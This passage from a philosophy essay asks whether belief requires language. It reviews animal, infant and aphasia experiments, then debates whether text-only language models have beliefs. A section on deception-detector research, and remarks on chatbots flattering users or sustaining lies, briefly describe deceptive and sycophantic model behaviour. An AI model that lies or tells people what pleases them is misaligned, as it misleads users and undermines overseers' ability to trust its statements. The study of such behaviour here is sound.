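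That possibility matters for the original experiment too. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats had the lithium injection straight afterwards, and half had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected straight afterwards did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after being ill also did less of the first action.

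Apparently, a rat has to find out that it no longer likes a food, much as a person who had food poisoning after eating oysters may order them again and discover at the first mouthful that they can't face them. Balleine and colleagues concluded that the actions just before the rat reaches the food depend on simple attraction and aversion, while earlier actions depend on the value the rat has found the food to have. If so, the first action in the sequence is better evidence of belief and desire working together.

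### Habits, and a pigeon that cannot leave a light alone

After enough training, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they have come to dislike. The movement looks the same, but the rat's current wants no longer control it. Such a rat might still believe that the lever brings pellets, just as a man who drives to his old office out of habit still knows that he has changed jobs.

It is also easy to mistake a purposeful action for a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens in studies of people when experimenters don't reduce the value of the outcome enough. Similarly, when rats that had worked for sugar water while hungry became thirsty instead, their behavior changed only if they had previously had the sugar water while thirsty. Someone who didn't know this might have concluded that the other rats had no goal.

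Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, worried more about seeing purposes where there are none than about missing real ones. People readily see purposes in a cat, and with a little encouragement they will see them in a sunflower turning toward the sun. Heyes and Dickinson wanted to know what would make us withdraw such a description. They proposed that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief about its result and a desire for that result.

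One of their examples is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal means food is coming, and pecks at the signal. The experimenters then change the setup so that any peck cancels the food. The pigeon pecks, gets nothing and gradually stops. Food then follows the signal again, so the pigeon goes back to pecking. The bird they describe went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and they report that the cycle can often continue indefinitely.

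Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably believe that its approach works, if it still gets food some of the time. They had in mind an experiment in which chicks ran after a food bowl that moved away as they approached, and reached food on about 30% of attempts. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the timing does not fit such a belief, because the pigeon gets food by not pecking, and getting the food makes it peck again. An association between the signal and food explains this, but a false belief that pecking brings food would not.

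The pigeon might still believe that food is coming when it sees the signal, even if the belief makes it do something stupid. Heyes and Dickinson admit that a belief could cause behavior that doesn't make sense given its content, but they ask how anyone would tell such a case from one with no belief. That seems a fair question, and it also explains why they prefer unnatural situations. Evolution can give an animal an unthinking response that works well in the wild, so the plover's display is weaker evidence of belief than a rat's response to a lever, which its ancestors never encountered.

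### Jays that remember what has gone off

Scrub jays hide food and dig it up later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this to find out what the birds remember. A jay hid peanuts in one side of a sand-filled tray and worms in the other, 120 hours apart, and could search the tray 4 hours after the second session. By then the worms had been buried for 124 hours if the jay had hidden them first, or 4 hours if it had hidden them second. Each tray had a different arrangement of Lego bricks around it so that the birds could tell the trays apart.

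One group of birds had already learned that worms are no good after 124 hours. For the final test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so the birds could not see or smell where it had been. When the worms had been hidden 4 hours earlier, 80% of this group searched the worm side first. After 124 hours, all of them went to the peanut side. A second group, for which the experimenters had always swapped old worms for fresh ones, went to the worm side first after both delays. So the first group's switch to peanuts was not due to forgetting where the older worms were.

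The birds had to combine what they knew about rotting with what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Somebody had taken the food from the trays, so a jay that dug on the worm side after 4 hours was looking for worms that were no longer there, as we would expect of a bird with a false belief about where its worms were.

The study used 23 jays, and six dropped out of the analysis because they didn't store both foods, leaving only five in the group that knew about rotting. But *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* replicates the result and addresses some alternative explanations. The birds might still not remember when they hid the worms, and only treat a faint memory as a sign of bad food. Even this cruder way of tracking time would require the bird to link the faintness to a particular food in a particular place.

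In 2003 Clayton, Dickinson and a colleague also let jays hide food and then discover that crickets spoil sooner than they had learned before. The jays changed where they searched for the food they had already hidden. This change is harder to explain by a fixed rule, because the jays had to apply new information to an old memory.

### Starzak and Newen's criteria

Starzak and Newen propose three conditions for crediting an animal with beliefs:

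- It has states that carry information and are not tied to one response, so that they can combine with each other and with different desires.
- These states have some structure, with separate parts for such things as objects, properties and places.
- The animal takes in new information, sorts it with what it already has, and corrects itself when the evidence changes.

Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex illustrates the condition about structure. He could identify the same object as red, round or wooden, and recognize each property in other things. Rats are another example. In a maze with eight arms, they can learn that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They can also quickly learn new combinations of food, place and time of day, which suggests that they represent each of these separately.

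This approach partly avoids Stich's problem about what the dog believes. We can find out that an animal uses information flexibly before we settle how to put that information into words. Starzak and Newen think an approximate report of the belief is enough, as it is with people. For example, saying that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow explains why she is painting him a picture, even though she couldn't say what an uncle is.

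Starzak and Newen think belief comes in degrees, even within one animal. Vervet monkeys' information about eagles and snakes is closely tied to particular ways of escaping, but they use what they know about one another's social relations in many ways. Starzak and Newen say that it should be big news if frogs turned out to have beliefs, not a result of redefining the word. Yet they are willing to credit honeybees with simple beliefs, because a bee learns how the sun moves and keeps track of where food is. Some readers will think this standard is too low, but a critic who wants a stricter one has to say what else a belief needs, and requiring that it be expressible in a sentence would assume what Davidson set out to prove.

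The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim distinguish two kinds of knowledge, in a scheme meant to include machines. Worldly knowledge is the kind people have of things and how they work, while instrumental knowledge is a grasp of a task's structure, shown by performing the task well. They credit language models with instrumental knowledge and possibly with some worldly knowledge. In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models.

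The rats have instrumental knowledge, meaning they know what their own actions will get them, and experimenters could reveal it by changing what the rats wanted. It is not obvious what a text-only model wants from producing text, so it is hard to know what an experimenter would devalue. An engineer could instruct the model to pursue a different goal and watch its answers change, but it might only be writing what someone with that goal would write.

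### Apes and infants watching someone search

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In one film, a man saw somebody in an ape suit hide in one of two haystacks, then left to fetch a stick. While he was gone, the ape-man moved to the other haystack and then ran away. When the man came back, 30 of the 40 apes looked at one of the haystacks before he reached either, and 20 of those 30 looked first at the one where he had last seen the ape-man. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. In a second experiment, with a hidden object and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the place where the man should have believed the object was. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

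The apes knew that both places were empty, so they weren't just looking at where the object was. But they might have been following a rule that people search where they last saw something. *The Pluralistic Evolution of Factive Mindreading* (Foster 2026) discusses a related distinction between mental states that can be false, such as belief, and those that can't, such as seeing and knowing. An animal might keep track of what others see and know without having any idea of a false belief.

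Kano, Krupenye and others tried to rule out simpler cues in 2019. Some apes first experienced an opaque barrier, and others experienced one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through up close. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a man stood behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked toward where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. Because the film was the same, nothing on the screen can explain the difference. The apes must have used their own experience to work out what the man could see, although they might still have been thinking only about what he could see, not what he believed.

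In the best-known infant study, published in 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested 56 15-month-old infants, who watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one condition, the toy then moved to a yellow box while she couldn't see it. Infants looked longer if she then reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than if she reached into the green one. If she had watched the toy move, they looked longer when she reached into the green box. Onishi and Baillargeon interpreted the longer looks as surprise, and concluded that the infants expected her to act on what she believed.

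Each group had only seven infants, and other laboratories have had mixed success with designs like this one. A related method has done worse. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked in advance at the place where someone with a false belief would search. Southgate and Csibra later joined a repeat of the study with 160 children, published in 2021. Only about half the children looked at the right place, whether the person's belief was false or true. The method therefore couldn't show whether the children understood false beliefs, because it didn't get them to predict the action.

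Louisa Kulke and colleagues had already tried four such looking tasks with adults in 2018. They replicated the result of only one, and that result disappeared when they removed features that could have explained it in another way. The ape films use the same kind of task, which is a reason for some caution about them, although the barrier experiment succeeded.

Psychologists call an interpretation "rich" if it credits infants with thoughts about other people's mental states, and "lean" if it credits them only with rules about behavior. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, prefers the rich interpretation because it has led to more fruitful research. That is a reason to keep working with it, but it could still be wrong. Cecilia Heyes has defended an even leaner account, in which infants look longer at some scenes only because the colors and movements differ more from what they have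 just watched.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether infants have beliefs at all. An infant who understands false belief has a belief about a belief, which is more than the rats or jays needed to be credited with belief. An infant who knows only that people reach for things where they last saw them still has an expectation about the woman and the boxes. The infant would lack that expectation only on something like Heyes's account, which would apply to this experiment but not to everything infants do.

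### People who have lost most of their language

Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man, S.A., whose aphasia was so severe that he could not produce sentences or reliably understand them. He could still work out what caused what in a series of events, and he passed false-belief tests in which he had to indicate what someone else would think was in a container with unexpected contents. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported on three men with severe aphasia who could not tell from the grammar whether a sentence was about a man killing a lion or a lion killing a man. They could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered, and calculations with brackets.

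S.A. still understood some single words, and all these men had learned to speak as children. Davidson could say that a person needs language to acquire beliefs but not to keep them. But that would retreat from the claim that only a creature that can interpret speech has beliefs, and he would still have to explain the jays and rats. He could dismiss each of those results as association or a simple rule, but he would need a different rule for nearly every experiment, while a belief about where the worms are or what the lever does explains much of the behavior at once. Together, these findings make it hard to maintain that belief requires language.

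The aphasia studies also differ in that everybody already accepted that S.A. had beliefs before his illness, when he could talk about them. The tests were meant to find out whether he had lost them along with his grammar. Researchers studying the animals and infants had only pressing, digging and looking as evidence. Like the case of the dog, these studies leave open whether belief requires a disposition to act, because a creature without one would have given the experimenters nothing to record.

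## A chatbot without tools: the argument that fluent text is not belief

An observer of a chatbot without tools has plenty of sentences to go on but no other behavior, the reverse of the situation with the rats and infants. The best-known argument that such sentences do not express beliefs is in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022, in print 2024).

Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. Bob often gets such things wrong, so she also asks BOT, a program built on a language model, and it gives the same answer. Alice might say that they both knew. Shanahan accepts this as a loose way of talking, but thinks that, strictly speaking, only Bob knows or believes anything about Burundi.

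Bob realizes that a person is asking, and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can open an atlas, ask someone who has lived there or argue the point with her, while BOT can do much less. In 2022 engineers could make something like BOT by placing hidden text before Alice's question, which introduced a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable AI and included a couple of sample questions with correct answers. The model then continued the script, and "Burundi" was a likely next line. Shanahan thinks that the further training chatbots now get doesn't change the point.

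### Predicting words and checking them

Shanahan gives separate reasons for denying belief to the bare model and to the whole program. The bare model, he argues, only predicts words. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a good model continues with "Neil Armstrong". After "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it continues with "the Shire", and after "Twinkle, twinkle", with "little star". To a reader, the first is a fact about the Moon, the second is a fact about a novel, and the nursery rhyme states no fact at all, but the model has produced likely words in all three cases.

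Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle, twinkle, little" makes no claim that anyone could know.

This shows the two kinds of knowledge differ, but a model could still have both. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that keeping track of the physics would be a good way to predict the next word of a physics textbook. Similarly, a model that treated Armstrong and Frodo alike would predict the text of an encyclopedia badly, because people write about real astronauts and invented hobbits differently. Shanahan wrote that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. This claim seems too strong and comes close to what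 Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

Shanahan argues differently about the whole program. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether BOT has beliefs, but he still answers no, because BOT has no external reality against which to measure its words. Nor can it use any other standard of truth, such as agreement with other speakers. This argument doesn't depend on prediction, so it would apply equally to any program that could only converse, however it worked.

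The remark about other speakers fits BOT, which answers one question, better than it fits a chatbot in a long conversation. Users often contradict chatbots, and a chatbot can take the correction into account in its next reply, but it can't go and see which of them was right.

In a footnote, Shanahan mentions that Davidson used a similar argument to question whether there can be belief without language, but says his own point is different. Davidson asked whether a creature that doesn't speak could believe anything, while Shanahan asks what else has to be in place before a sentence expresses a belief. A dog that fails Davidson's test might do well on Shanahan's requirement of contact with the world, since it can run round the oak and find no cat.

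### The pot of water

Shanahan argued that the word "belief" doesn't always suit what a chatbot writes, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. Many readers took him to mean that a language model is nothing but a word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replied that he had been writing about how to use the word, not about what belief ultimately is.

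Shanahan thinks the word "belief" belongs first of all to scenes like this one. Somebody asks whether a pot is full of water. Another person walks over, looks in and reports back, and both behave differently as a result. A chatbot without tools cannot look into the pot. Shanahan is happy to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" she wrote a paper he has never heard of, because this helps make sense of the conversation. He denies only that the word applies in its full sense, and he thinks it needs fewer caveats as engineers add images, tools and a body.

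Anyone who argues from how people use a word has to take their actual usage seriously, and people do talk about what chatbots think. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats this practice as a reason to ascribe beliefs to language models, though one that further facts could outweigh. It recommends more caution about ascribing consciousness, which requires more of a system than belief does.

We say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed, but nobody asks the watch to get it right next time, and Shanahan treats this as a sign that we are only using a figure of speech. People do ask this of chatbots, and within the same conversation it often works. By that test, saying that a chatbot thinks something is more than a figure of speech, although the chatbot is still very different from the person who looked into the pot.

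### Most people have never seen the border

Bob has probably never been to Rwanda or Burundi. He probably learned that Burundi is south of Rwanda from a map at school or from somebody else. If he can believe this based on other people's reports, it isn't obvious why a chatbot can't.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the connection with cats. Cats cause people to write about cats, and training on this writing causes the network's cat-related states. Surveyors, mapmakers and authors connect the border of Burundi to a chatbot in the same way. This chain is longer than the one from the border to Bob, but chains of this sort also connect Bob to Julius Caesar. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a representation need not be caused by the thing it represents. A drop in air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings on a storm, so the needle indicates the storm without being caused by it.

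Shanahan's answer resembles Davidson's point about basic cases. He claimed that a being must be able to check some things against the world before it can have any beliefs about it, not that it must check every belief in person. Bob learned about Burundi from an atlas, but he has checked many other things by looking, such as what is in a pot. The appeal to reports shows that a believer can get this belief from text, but not that it could get every belief that way.

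In a 2020 story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very intelligent octopus learns about two islands only from the messages people send between them. It taps the telegraph cable, and after listening for long enough it can imitate either of the two people who use the cable. One day, one of them writes about a catapult she has just invented. Bender and Koller think the octopus would not understand the message, because it has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands.

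Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about what the octopus can represent, but they think the story leaves out the possibility that it could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, just as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. Chemists came to believe in atoms long before anyone had an image of one, but they could run an experiment when they were unsure. The octopus has only the messages the islanders happen to send. Its evidence would be worse, perhaps much worse, but poor evidence normally makes a belief unreliable and doesn't prevent anyone from having it.

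### A life conducted in text

Goldstein and Levinstein also ask us to imagine a human who acts only through text, and they see no barrier to this person having beliefs and desires. For example, a woman who cannot leave her bed might work as a translator, order her shopping, play chess by email and quarrel with her brother, all on a keyboard. If she typed that the milk had gone off, nobody would doubt that she believed it.

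But she knows about the milk because she smelled it. The example limits her actions but not her senses. It is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks that belief requires more action than typing, which is the objection Goldstein and Levinstein had in mind. It is a weaker reply to Shanahan, who objects that a chatbot can't find out about the pot. The translator could look into the pot and type the answer if someone carried it to her bed.

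To make her more like the chatbot, we would have to take away her senses too, from birth, so that only text ever reached her. Most people then become less confident that she would have beliefs, partly because it is hard to see how she would have learned to read. Even then she would get hungry and bored, so she would want things, and typing could be a way of getting them. We don't know of anything that a chatbot needs in this way. The example shows that writing can be enough behavior for a believer who has much else, such as senses and needs, but it doesn't show how much of that she could lose and still have beliefs.

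### Whether producing text is acting

One could instead argue that a chatbot does act. Resigning, proposing marriage and ordering a taxi are all actions, and people do them by sending messages. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that text offers enough options to count as a full range of actions. They cite experiments that Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues published in 2024, in which chatbots played economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other, the receiver, can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. The older of two versions of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had already played as the receiver. The newer version kept its offers the same, but as the receiver it asked for a smaller share if it had already played as the proposer.

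This looks like learning from having played the other side, although the money was imaginary and every move produced only more text.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that if humans wrote what language models write, we would take them to be acting for reasons. We would assume that they wanted to be helpful and believed that their words answered the question. Frankish then asks whether we should assume the same about the models.

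"Action" has a stronger and a weaker sense. In Frankish's sense, an action is something done for a reason, and having a reason normally involves believing something. We would then have to know that the chatbot had beliefs before we could call its text action, so we couldn't use the action as evidence for the beliefs. If "action" only means having effects, then a chatbot acts when Alice books a flight because of what it told her, but a smoke alarm acts in this sense too.

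Adams and Dickinson avoided this circularity by making their rats averse to the food, but nobody has an equally clear way to do the same to a text-only chatbot. So the fact that people act by writing answers the objection that a chatbot does nothing, but it gives us little reason to think that the chatbot believes what it writes.

### When a model asserts both a claim and its denial

If a man tells you that the ice on a pond is safe but tells his daughter that it isn't, you can find out what he thinks by seeing whether he goes skating. A chatbot without tools can also tell one user that the ice is safe and another that it isn't, but it takes no actions that you could check its statements against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* because anyone who wants to catch an AI system lying must first know what it believes.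 They write that for a model that never acts, it is not obvious what evidence should decide which of two conflicting statements is its true belief.

They contrast such a model with an animal. We usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, such as food, a mate or escape, so we can infer a belief from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure about both the desires and the beliefs.

More conversation can sometimes help. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied prompts that give a model a role. In one, the model is a secret agent under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe after a possible break-in. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, and described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When a user responded after prompts like this that the roleplaying could stop, Gemini almost always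 went back to describing itself as Google's model.

Gemini behaved differently when its instructions stated that it was Qwen, another company's model. It was then very hard to convince Gemini that it was not Qwen, and Smith and colleagues think the instructions had really changed what it believed about itself. They considered whether Gemini was merely following orders, but telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

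So an observer who has only text can tell some pretending from something more settled by asking follow-up questions, much as people ask "Seriously?" The method fails in the most important case, a sustained lie, because a model keeping up a lie would answer those questions just as a sincere one would.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability like this may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two ways to deal with it. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one that called the ice safe and the one that called it dangerous are like two people who disagree. Or perhaps all the answers serve one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and the model sometimes writes what it doesn't believe.

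Neither suggestion helps much with a text-only model. Dividing the model up by conversation doesn't help if it contradicts itself within one conversation. And if it writes whatever pleases people, its text is poor evidence of its beliefs, and there is no other evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves leave the question open.

When a chatbot contradicts itself, the first problem is that its statements are poor evidence of what it believes. A suspect who signs two incompatible confessions still believes something about where he was that night. For a representationalist, a chatbot might similarly have an internal state that determines which of its statements it believes. An interpretationist has less room to say this, because if no belief makes good sense of everything the chatbot writes and would write, then on that view there is no further fact about what it believes.

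### Belief with an asterisk

In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel says that for those who define belief by behavior, whether a text-based model can have beliefs depends on which dispositions belief requires. If it requires dispositions to move a body around in the world we share, a robot might have beliefs but a purely text-based model never could, however good its text became. If dispositions to use language are enough, a text-based model could have beliefs too.

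Because Schwitzgebel also counts private reactions such as surprise, he thinks that a system with no conscious experiences at all would be an in-between case at best. He expects people to disagree for a long time about which AI systems are conscious, and in the meantime they will want to talk about what these systems "think". For this purpose he introduces belief*, pronounced with the asterisk if anyone can manage it, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* a claim if:

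- it consistently outputs the claim, or something equivalent, when someone asks about it directly;
- it frequently does so when the claim bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it and its other beliefs*;
- it commonly draws conclusions from the claim, together with its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it is about to write;
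- all this stays fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against the claim.

These conditions rely on language rather than action. They are deliberately vague, like the conditions for being an extravert, and Schwitzgebel thinks a system need only meet them well enough for the purpose at hand.

On March 11, 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron. It explained that manganese is number 25, so the element would be number 27, "which is iron". Then it correctly listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it simply got the answer right or wrong.

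Someone thinking aloud might also start with iron and end with cobalt, but would normally withdraw the first answer. Schwitzgebel concluded that the model had no belief* about which element it was. He thought that the models of early 2025 generally failed his conditions, although they did much better on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He also noted that this was changing fast.

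### How newer models hold up

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this common knowledge by trying to talk 16 models into five falsehoods, including that the Earth is flat, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. Eight models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were their successors in February 2026. The researchers used the same 20 challenges in every conversation. In some they appealed to friendship and trust, and in others they argued that a model trained on text has no right to be sure of anything. They offered no evidence specifically about the Earth or Barcelona.

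At first the models firmly rejected the falsehoods, but all of the October models eventually gave in, typically after three to eight turns. The February models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted better. Some of them recognized the appeals to friendship as a tactic and refused to go along, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. But they gradually gave in to the philosophical arguments, and Sokol and colleagues found some way to shift the position of every model they tested.

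The standard was harsh. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once. Either accepting the falsehood or suspending judgment counted as giving way. They also didn't try the same script on people, and after an hour of skeptical argument some people might well agree that they can't be certain the Earth is round.

But we could tell from such people's actions what they still believed. David Hume reported that his skeptical doubts faded after he dined and played backgammon. Someone who suspends judgment about the shape of the Earth in a seminar and then books a flight round the world has conceded a point in debate but kept the belief that the Earth is round. A chatbot does nothing comparable to booking the flight, so it is unclear whether the pressure changed a belief or only what the model wrote.

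In one conversation, for example, GPT-4o, an older model, accepted that the Earth was flat, then explained that ships only recede and do not sink below the horizon, and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Schwitzgebel counts drawing out such consequences as part of belief*, but anyone who had agreed to tell a story would do the same.

An older, opposite objection to machine belief draws on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that believing something requires the ability to give it up in the face of strong evidence. One might think that a language model lacks this ability because its weights no longer change after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does adjust to what it reads within a conversation, but the results of Sokol and colleagues suggest that it may adjust too readily. Schwitzgebel's last condition covers both faults, since it requires a claim to persist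 under mere pressure and change in response to evidence.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to put a number on staying put. Suppose that a model gives equally strong support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The claim about Oslo is then the more fragile one, although the two look the same when taken singly. To measure this, they pair a claim *P* with each other statement *x* that the model does not reject, and estimate how probable the model takes *P* to be, given *x*. The stability of *P* is the share of these statements that leave it above the threshold *t* for counting as a belief:

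$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

*P* has a stability of 0.88 if it stays above the threshold given 176 of the 200 other statements that a model does not reject. Dies and colleagues tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, estimating the probabilities from the models' internal states. Typical stability was 0.88 for claims about where cities are, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for what medicines treat. They also challenged the models in conversation and compared claims that had equal support but different stability. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable claims shifted more on average.

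Smolin and Wilder tested more capable models and found that the best of them contradicted themselves much less often. The wavering over manganese was therefore largely a problem with the models of that time. In the models that Dies and colleagues tested, a claim about Oslo and a claim about a medicine can still differ a good deal in how stable they are. This fits Schwitzgebel's expectation that there will be no sharp line where a model's beliefs* stop.

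## Whether speaking already requires belief

There may be a quicker route to belief than checking how steady a chatbot's answers are. If you ask Claude for the capital of Spain, it writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Perhaps anything that can tell you this must already have beliefs, because without any it would have nothing to tell. Each of the following claims is tempting, but they can't all be true:

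- Genuine speech requires belief.
- Text-only language models genuinely speak.
- Text-only language models have no beliefs.

If speaking requires belief, someone who is sure that models speak can conclude that they have beliefs, while someone who is sure that models have no beliefs can conclude that they don't speak.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) sets out a nearly identical puzzle about intentions. Chatbot text seems meaningful, philosophers have often held that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots seem to have no such intention. The two puzzles are connected because anyone who intends to inform you of something must have some beliefs, such as the belief that you can read.

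### The candle and the wet umbrella

Davidson argued that a dog has no beliefs because it has no language. He also held the converse, that speakers must have beliefs. In "Thought and Talk" he treated this as evident, since to speak is to express thoughts. Suppose a woman says "The candle is out." To be speaking English, she must intend her words to be true only if a certain candle is out, and believe that they are words of that kind. She probably pays no attention to these thoughts, but Davidson held that without any thoughts of this sort she would not be speaking.

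Someone who says that the candle is out need not believe it, because she may be lying. But a liar needs plenty of other beliefs, for instance that the candle is still burning and that her hearer can't see it. So Davidson's premise is that speech requires some beliefs, not that speakers believe what they say. Even if this premise applies to Claude, it doesn't follow that Claude believes Madrid is the capital of Spain when it says so.

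Paul Grice gave a related account of meaning in 1957. If a man leaves a wet umbrella where his wife will find it, she may work out that it is raining, but he hasn't told her so. To tell her, he must intend her to believe it partly because she recognizes this intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions. Engineers train a chatbot to produce replies that score well on a measure built from people's ratings, and nothing guarantees that the measure favors one message over another. A flattering chatbot might begin with "Yes" whichever of two answers it went on to give, because people like to read "Yes".

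This is a reason for doubt, but as with predicting words, we can't tell from the training alone what the network became. Informing people may have been a good way to get good ratings.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give up the claim that models have no beliefs. They start from what anyone can observe in a conversation. ChatGPT answers questions and suggests things to do on a weekend in Paris. If it names John McDowell as the author of *The Varieties of Reference* and a user replies that Gareth Evans wrote it, it admits the mistake and corrects itself. Cappelen and Dever then argue step by step:

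1. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about that topic.
2. Anything that knows things also believes them.
3. Anything that answers questions is acting, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.

They conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and plans.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) describes inferring belief from knowledge as the easiest way to argue that models have beliefs, but adds that a state can represent the world without being a belief. When you imagine rain, for example, you represent rain without believing that it is raining. The inference from knowledge to belief can also be disputed. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who insists that he knows no English history and then, apparently guessing, gives the right date for Elizabeth I's death. Radford thought the man knew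 the date, having once learned it, but didn't believe it.

Cappelen and Dever can accept a few exceptions, because they offer the steps as good evidence, not definitions. They ask what would follow if we granted that Claude had answered a question but denied that it knew the answer. We give students exams because correct answers show what they know. If Claude's correct answers don't show what it knows, they argue, its continued success looks like a fluke.

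Even if Claude has no beliefs, its correct answers wouldn't have to be a fluke. A printed encyclopedia is reliable about capitals because the people who wrote it knew them, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia knows anything. Unlike an encyclopedia, Claude can deal with questions that nobody has asked before. That ability needs an explanation, but we can't assume the explanation is belief.

#### How good are people at spotting minds?

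Cappelen and Dever also defend their starting point by arguing that people are excellent at telling what has a mind. They estimate the success rate at well over 99%. People don't think that a sidewalk has beliefs, or that their neighbors have none. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled some of its users only briefly, if at all. People all over the world now find that chatbots understand and answer them, and Cappelen and Dever take this as strong evidence that chatbots do.

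The success rate proves less than it seems to. Imagine that someone judges 10,000 things over the years, nearly all of them people, pets and household objects, and that ten are fluent talkers without minds. If she is wrong about all ten and right about everything else, her success rate is

$$\frac{9{,}990}{10{,}000} = 99.9\%.$$

She would still be no good at telling when a fluent talker has no mind. Cappelen and Dever consider whether our skill is actually in recognizing people, who happen to have minds. They reply that we also readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But a novelist who invents a talking cloud usually also tells us that it has plans and worries.

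They then consider whether people are only speaking loosely. If you say your refrigerator is angry with you and a friend asks whether it can really be angry, you take it back. But if you say ChatGPT told you how to get from Heathrow to central London, you will probably stand by it and describe the route. This suggests people mean what they say about ChatGPT. However, you would also insist that your spell-checker really found a mistake, without inferring that it has beliefs. Stone and Stojnić likewise note that we say a test or a search "found" something.

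#### Whether the argument begs the question

Someone who thinks models have no beliefs may complain that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Cappelen and Dever agree that some evidence is too close to the conclusion. You can't persuade someone who doubts that the Loch Ness monster exists by pointing out that people have seen it, because they also doubt that anyone has. You would need photographs, or reports of sightings. But Cappelen and Dever think no starting point will convince everyone, and that theirs at least appeals to most people who don't already have a theory.

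Cappelen and Dever also think it is a mistake to start with existing theories of belief and check whether language models satisfy them, which is the usual order of inquiry and the one Goldstein and Levinstein follow. They point out that biologists didn't need a theory of what makes something a frog before they could find frogs to study. That is a fair point about frogs, but people once thought whales were fish, and it took some theory to correct them.

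"Answer", like "action", has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, something answers a question if it produces a reply that settles the question. Nearly everyone agrees that chatbots do this. Davidson's computer with the airline timetable does it too, though on his view it knows nothing about flights. In the stronger sense, to answer is to try to inform someone, which already involves intentions and beliefs. A skeptic has no reason to grant that chatbots answer in this sense.

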